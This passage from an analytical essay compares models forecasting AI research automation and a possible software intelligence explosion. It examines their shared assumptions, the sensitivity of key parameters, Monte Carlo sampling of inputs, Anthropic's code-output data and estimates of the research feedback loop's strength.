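Kwa made most of his modelling choices to err towards later dates, and names Cobb-Douglas as the exception. He argues that the ratio of effective labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold during the period that matters. By the earlier table, Cobb-Douglas would then overstate research output by about 10% to 50% relative to ρ = −0.15, which is tolerable given the other uncertainties. Assuming that automated tasks never cause delay probably also brings the date forward.

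The agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it seems because they share several assumptions. Both use the same kind of growth equation, measure progress by effective compute and assume that automation follows an S-curve as effective compute grows. Kwa also chose his path for compute after 2030 to approximate the AI Futures Model's. If effective compute stopped driving automation in this way, both forecasts would fail.

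The models also forecast different things. METR's note presents its model as a guide to when AI will automate research, not how fast progress will be afterwards. The AI Futures Model's fast runs reach superintelligence by about mid-2031 because they include full automation of coding and superhuman research taste, which Kwa's model leaves out. The simpler model still predicts near-complete automation in the early to mid-2030s, but the comparison does not test the explosive growth that might follow.

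The largest disagreement concerns the "doubling difficulty growth factor", the single parameter that moves the AI Futures Model's date for a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2049. It is the ratio of the progress needed for each doubling of the time horizon to the progress needed for the doubling before. If AI starts at a horizon of one hour and coding becomes fully automatic at 125 working years, the horizon must double 18 times. With a factor of 1, those doublings require 18 times as much progress as the first one. With a factor of 0.9 they require 8.5 times as much, and with 0.8 only 4.9.

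Slower growth in compute and staff then widens the gap. AI can meet a small enough requirement before 2030, while growth is still rapid, but meeting a larger one takes decades of slower growth. The gap also depends on the other inputs. With the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, switching from accelerating to steady doublings delays the automated programmer by only about five years, to 2034.

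Kwa avoids this parameter by leaving out time horizons, but he still has to specify how quickly progress turns into automation, which he does with 1/*v*. At the starting growth rates, raising 1/*v* from 1.5 to 4.2 delays the date from about the start of 2029 to spring 2034. In his own sensitivity analysis, 1/*v* and β likewise have the largest effects.

Kwa hopes to estimate *v* by measuring how much AI speeds up researchers at several dates, but the measurements would have to be very accurate. Suppose AI automated 37.5% of research at the start of 2026, and effective compute had grown 13-fold over the previous year. Then 1/*v* is 1.5 if the automated share a year earlier was 10%, and 4.4 if it was 25%. Those shares correspond to speed-ups of 1.11 and 1.33, so an error of that size in one old measurement would cover his entire range for 1/*v*.

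### Drawing the parameters at random

Both models handle uncertain inputs by Monte Carlo simulation, drawing new parameter values for each run. The resulting spread of dates reflects the modeller's uncertainty about the inputs, but not about the equations. When the AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 model, its forecast for full automation of coding moved 3 to 5 years later, more because of changes to the model than because of new evidence.

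*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, Forethought, 2025) starts where Kwa's model stops, at the point where a company can replace every human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The number of chips stays fixed from then on, so only software improves.

Research labour is now proportional to *S*, and each doubling of software takes

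2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

times as long as the one before. Here *p* is the feedback exponent α, and *r* is α/β, so progress accelerates when *r* exceeds 1. The program lowers *r* by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at an assumed limit on how good software can become. It draws four inputs:

- The initial speed-up in software progress, from 2 to 32, with a median of 8.
- *r*, from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
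- *p*, from 0.15 to 0.6, with a median of 0.3.
- The distance to the limit, from 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates.

The distance follows a uniform distribution. The others are log-uniform, so a value between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 4 and 8.

All four depend on judgement. For *r*, Davidson and Houlden start with an estimate of 1.4 from the history of computer vision. They double it because better training also makes AI more capable, then raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments has stopped growing, to 1.7 because researchers no longer have ever-larger machines to explore, and to 1.2 because the easiest gains will already have been made. A modest change to any of these steps could push the final value below 1.

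The results are probabilities that several years of ordinary AI progress, from both chips and software, will happen in a short period. The table compares them with a much simpler calculation, in which software progress keeps its initial speed-up throughout, with no feedback and no limit. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so making three years of AI progress in one year requires software progress to speed up at least sixfold. Under their distribution, the probability of that is 60%.

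| Progress | Within a year: simulation | Within a year: constant speed | Within 4 months: simulation | Within 4 months: constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 60% | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 17% | 12% | 0% |

Over a year, runs that accelerate roughly cancel out runs that slow down or reach the limit, so the headline one-year figures are almost the same as the input probabilities for the initial speed-up. Feedback affects the four-month figures much more, since a run can accelerate briefly before it slows.

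The initial speed-up therefore needs the closest scrutiny, and the evidence for it is thin. When five researchers were asked directly about overall AI progress, their average answer implied a tenfold speed-up in software. Their separate estimates for each source of improvement implied a 28-fold speed-up, and a Cobb-Douglas calculation gives 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier improvements.

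They also tested two variants. Allowing time to retrain each new generation of AI hardly changed the results. Starting from today's AI, with a gradual rise in automation, nearly doubled the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one, to 32%. They attribute this rise to the second variant's more favourable values for *r* and for the distance to the limit. They still see both variants as consistent with their overall conclusion.

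### Inputs with a shared cause

Drawing inputs independently can make a forecast look too certain. Suppose a result is the product of two factors, and each could plausibly be three times too high or too low. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale the combined error is √2 times as large as each one, so the product is uncertain by a factor of 3^√2, or about 4.7. If both factors are always wrong in the same direction, the product is uncertain by a factor of 9.

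Forethought defends drawing *r* and *p* independently, even though both contain α. The best evidence is about *r* itself, because it comes from comparing the growth of software with the growth of research effort. If *r* is known to be 2, a higher α implies a higher β. This is a sound reason to draw *r* directly instead of calculating it from separate guesses at α and β.

The sampling doesn't account for the link between *p* and the initial speed-up, which both depend on how far research relies on labour and how far on experiments. In Davidson and Houlden's Cobb-Douglas calculation, a labour share of 0.5 gives a speed-up of 15 and a *p* of 0.3. A share of 0.3 would give 5 and 0.18, and a share of 0.7 would give 45 and 0.42. A larger initial speed-up therefore comes with a higher *p*, which makes later progress speed up or slow down more sharply. Independent draws can pair a large speed-up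 with a low *p*, so they probably give too little weight to the most dramatic outcomes. Davidson and Houlden expect their uncertainty about the parameter values to matter much more than the sampling method, which is reasonable for a calculation they call rough.

### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa's model can hardly be backtested, but data from inside AI companies may offer another way to check it. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July 2026, Kwa tried to estimate how much more research this represents.

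He treats research as a combination of coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and discussion. In the Cobb-Douglas version, if coding took up half of a researcher's time and AI makes coding eight times as productive but helps with nothing else, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

The estimate hardly changes with how easily code and other work can substitute for each other, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities of substitution (σ) from 0.5 to 2. If the two are strong complements, researchers shift time away from coding, so eight times as much code must mean that AI made each hour of coding far more productive. A smaller gain per hour explains the same total if they are close substitutes, because researchers then spend more hours coding. The estimate's stability is partly luck, since the effect of σ cancels almost exactly when code output rises by a factor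 of *e*², or about 7.4.

The estimate is much more sensitive to the share of time spent on coding. It would be 4.3 if that share were 70%, and exactly 2 if it were a third. Kwa says he is unsure about this share and that a fuller analysis should vary it.

Code quality is a further problem, because AI may take more lines to do the same job and researchers may ask for programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. In METR's early-2025 experiment, open-source developers allowed to use AI wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task. Kwa also tried a version in which AI helps less with important code, which gives a range of 2.3 to 2.7. Adding a correction for wordiness lowers the range to 1.8 to 2.1. His central estimate is about 2.5.

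Colleagues of Kwa at METR disagree. Nate Rush accepts that a doubling is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is about 2.7-fold. In the Cobb-Douglas version, that increase raises research output by a factor of only 1.6.

These figures describe researchers' own output. Progress also depends on compute, so a 2.8-fold gain in that output might speed up research as a whole by a factor of only about 1.8. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the acceleration was well short of a doubling.

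In the central path of Kwa's February model, AI automates about 48% of research by mid-2026. A 2.5-fold gain would require AI to automate at least 60%, which would put Anthropic ahead of that path. Under Rush's assumptions, the minimum is 39%, so Anthropic could be behind it. We can't yet tell from the data whether the model is too fast or too slow, even for Anthropic, the one company that published them.

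### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the strength of the loop as a whole. Their condition for an acceleration that sustains itself is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

1. The return to research, which they estimate by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. They take both to be threefold a year, so the return is 1.
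2. The effect of more capable AI on research effort.
3. The effect of better algorithms on capability. On a scale that combines many benchmarks, the Epoch Capabilities Index, they put this at 6.5.

The second number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, which means each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps that the figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents. At 9%, the three numbers multiply to about 0.6, too little for a self-sustaining acceleration. They add that the figure has been rising and that the condition could be met in the near future.

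If the product stayed at 0.6 while staff and compute kept growing at a constant rate, software progress would still eventually be about 2.4 times as fast as without the loop.

The conclusion also depends on which published estimates are used in the formula. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic efficiency growth ranging from 1.5 to 10 times a year. At 10 times a year, with everything else unchanged, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below their estimate of 9%. If research effort is growing faster than they assume, the threshold could instead rise. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If computing power for AI researchers made up 10% of research spending and grew at that pace for a year, the threshold would rise to about 27%.

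Even a loop that passes the test might not keep accelerating. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one. Making that process infinitely efficient would halve the compute needed, and progress would then stall until AI could improve the other. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also point out that AI could become very good at optimising algorithms without improving as fast at other work, in which case research would accelerate but the wider economy would not.

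In a July note on an earlier version of the paper, two of its authors at METR (2026) call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They list several bottlenecks that could end an acceleration but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The small models give very different values for the loop's strength. With central inputs, Kwa's model gives a product of about 0.04 in January 2026 and about 0.11 once AI does nearly everything. Both values are low because labour has a small weight in his equation and automation responds slowly to better software. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate for today is more than ten times the first figure, and Forethought's median of 1.2 for full automation is about ten times the second. The product has little effect on Kwa's date, but it affects any forecast of what happens after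 that date.

AI companies could narrow the range with data they already hold. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. They also ask for a randomised trial that gives some researchers a more capable model than others and compares how much each group gets done, which would directly measure the least certain of the three numbers.
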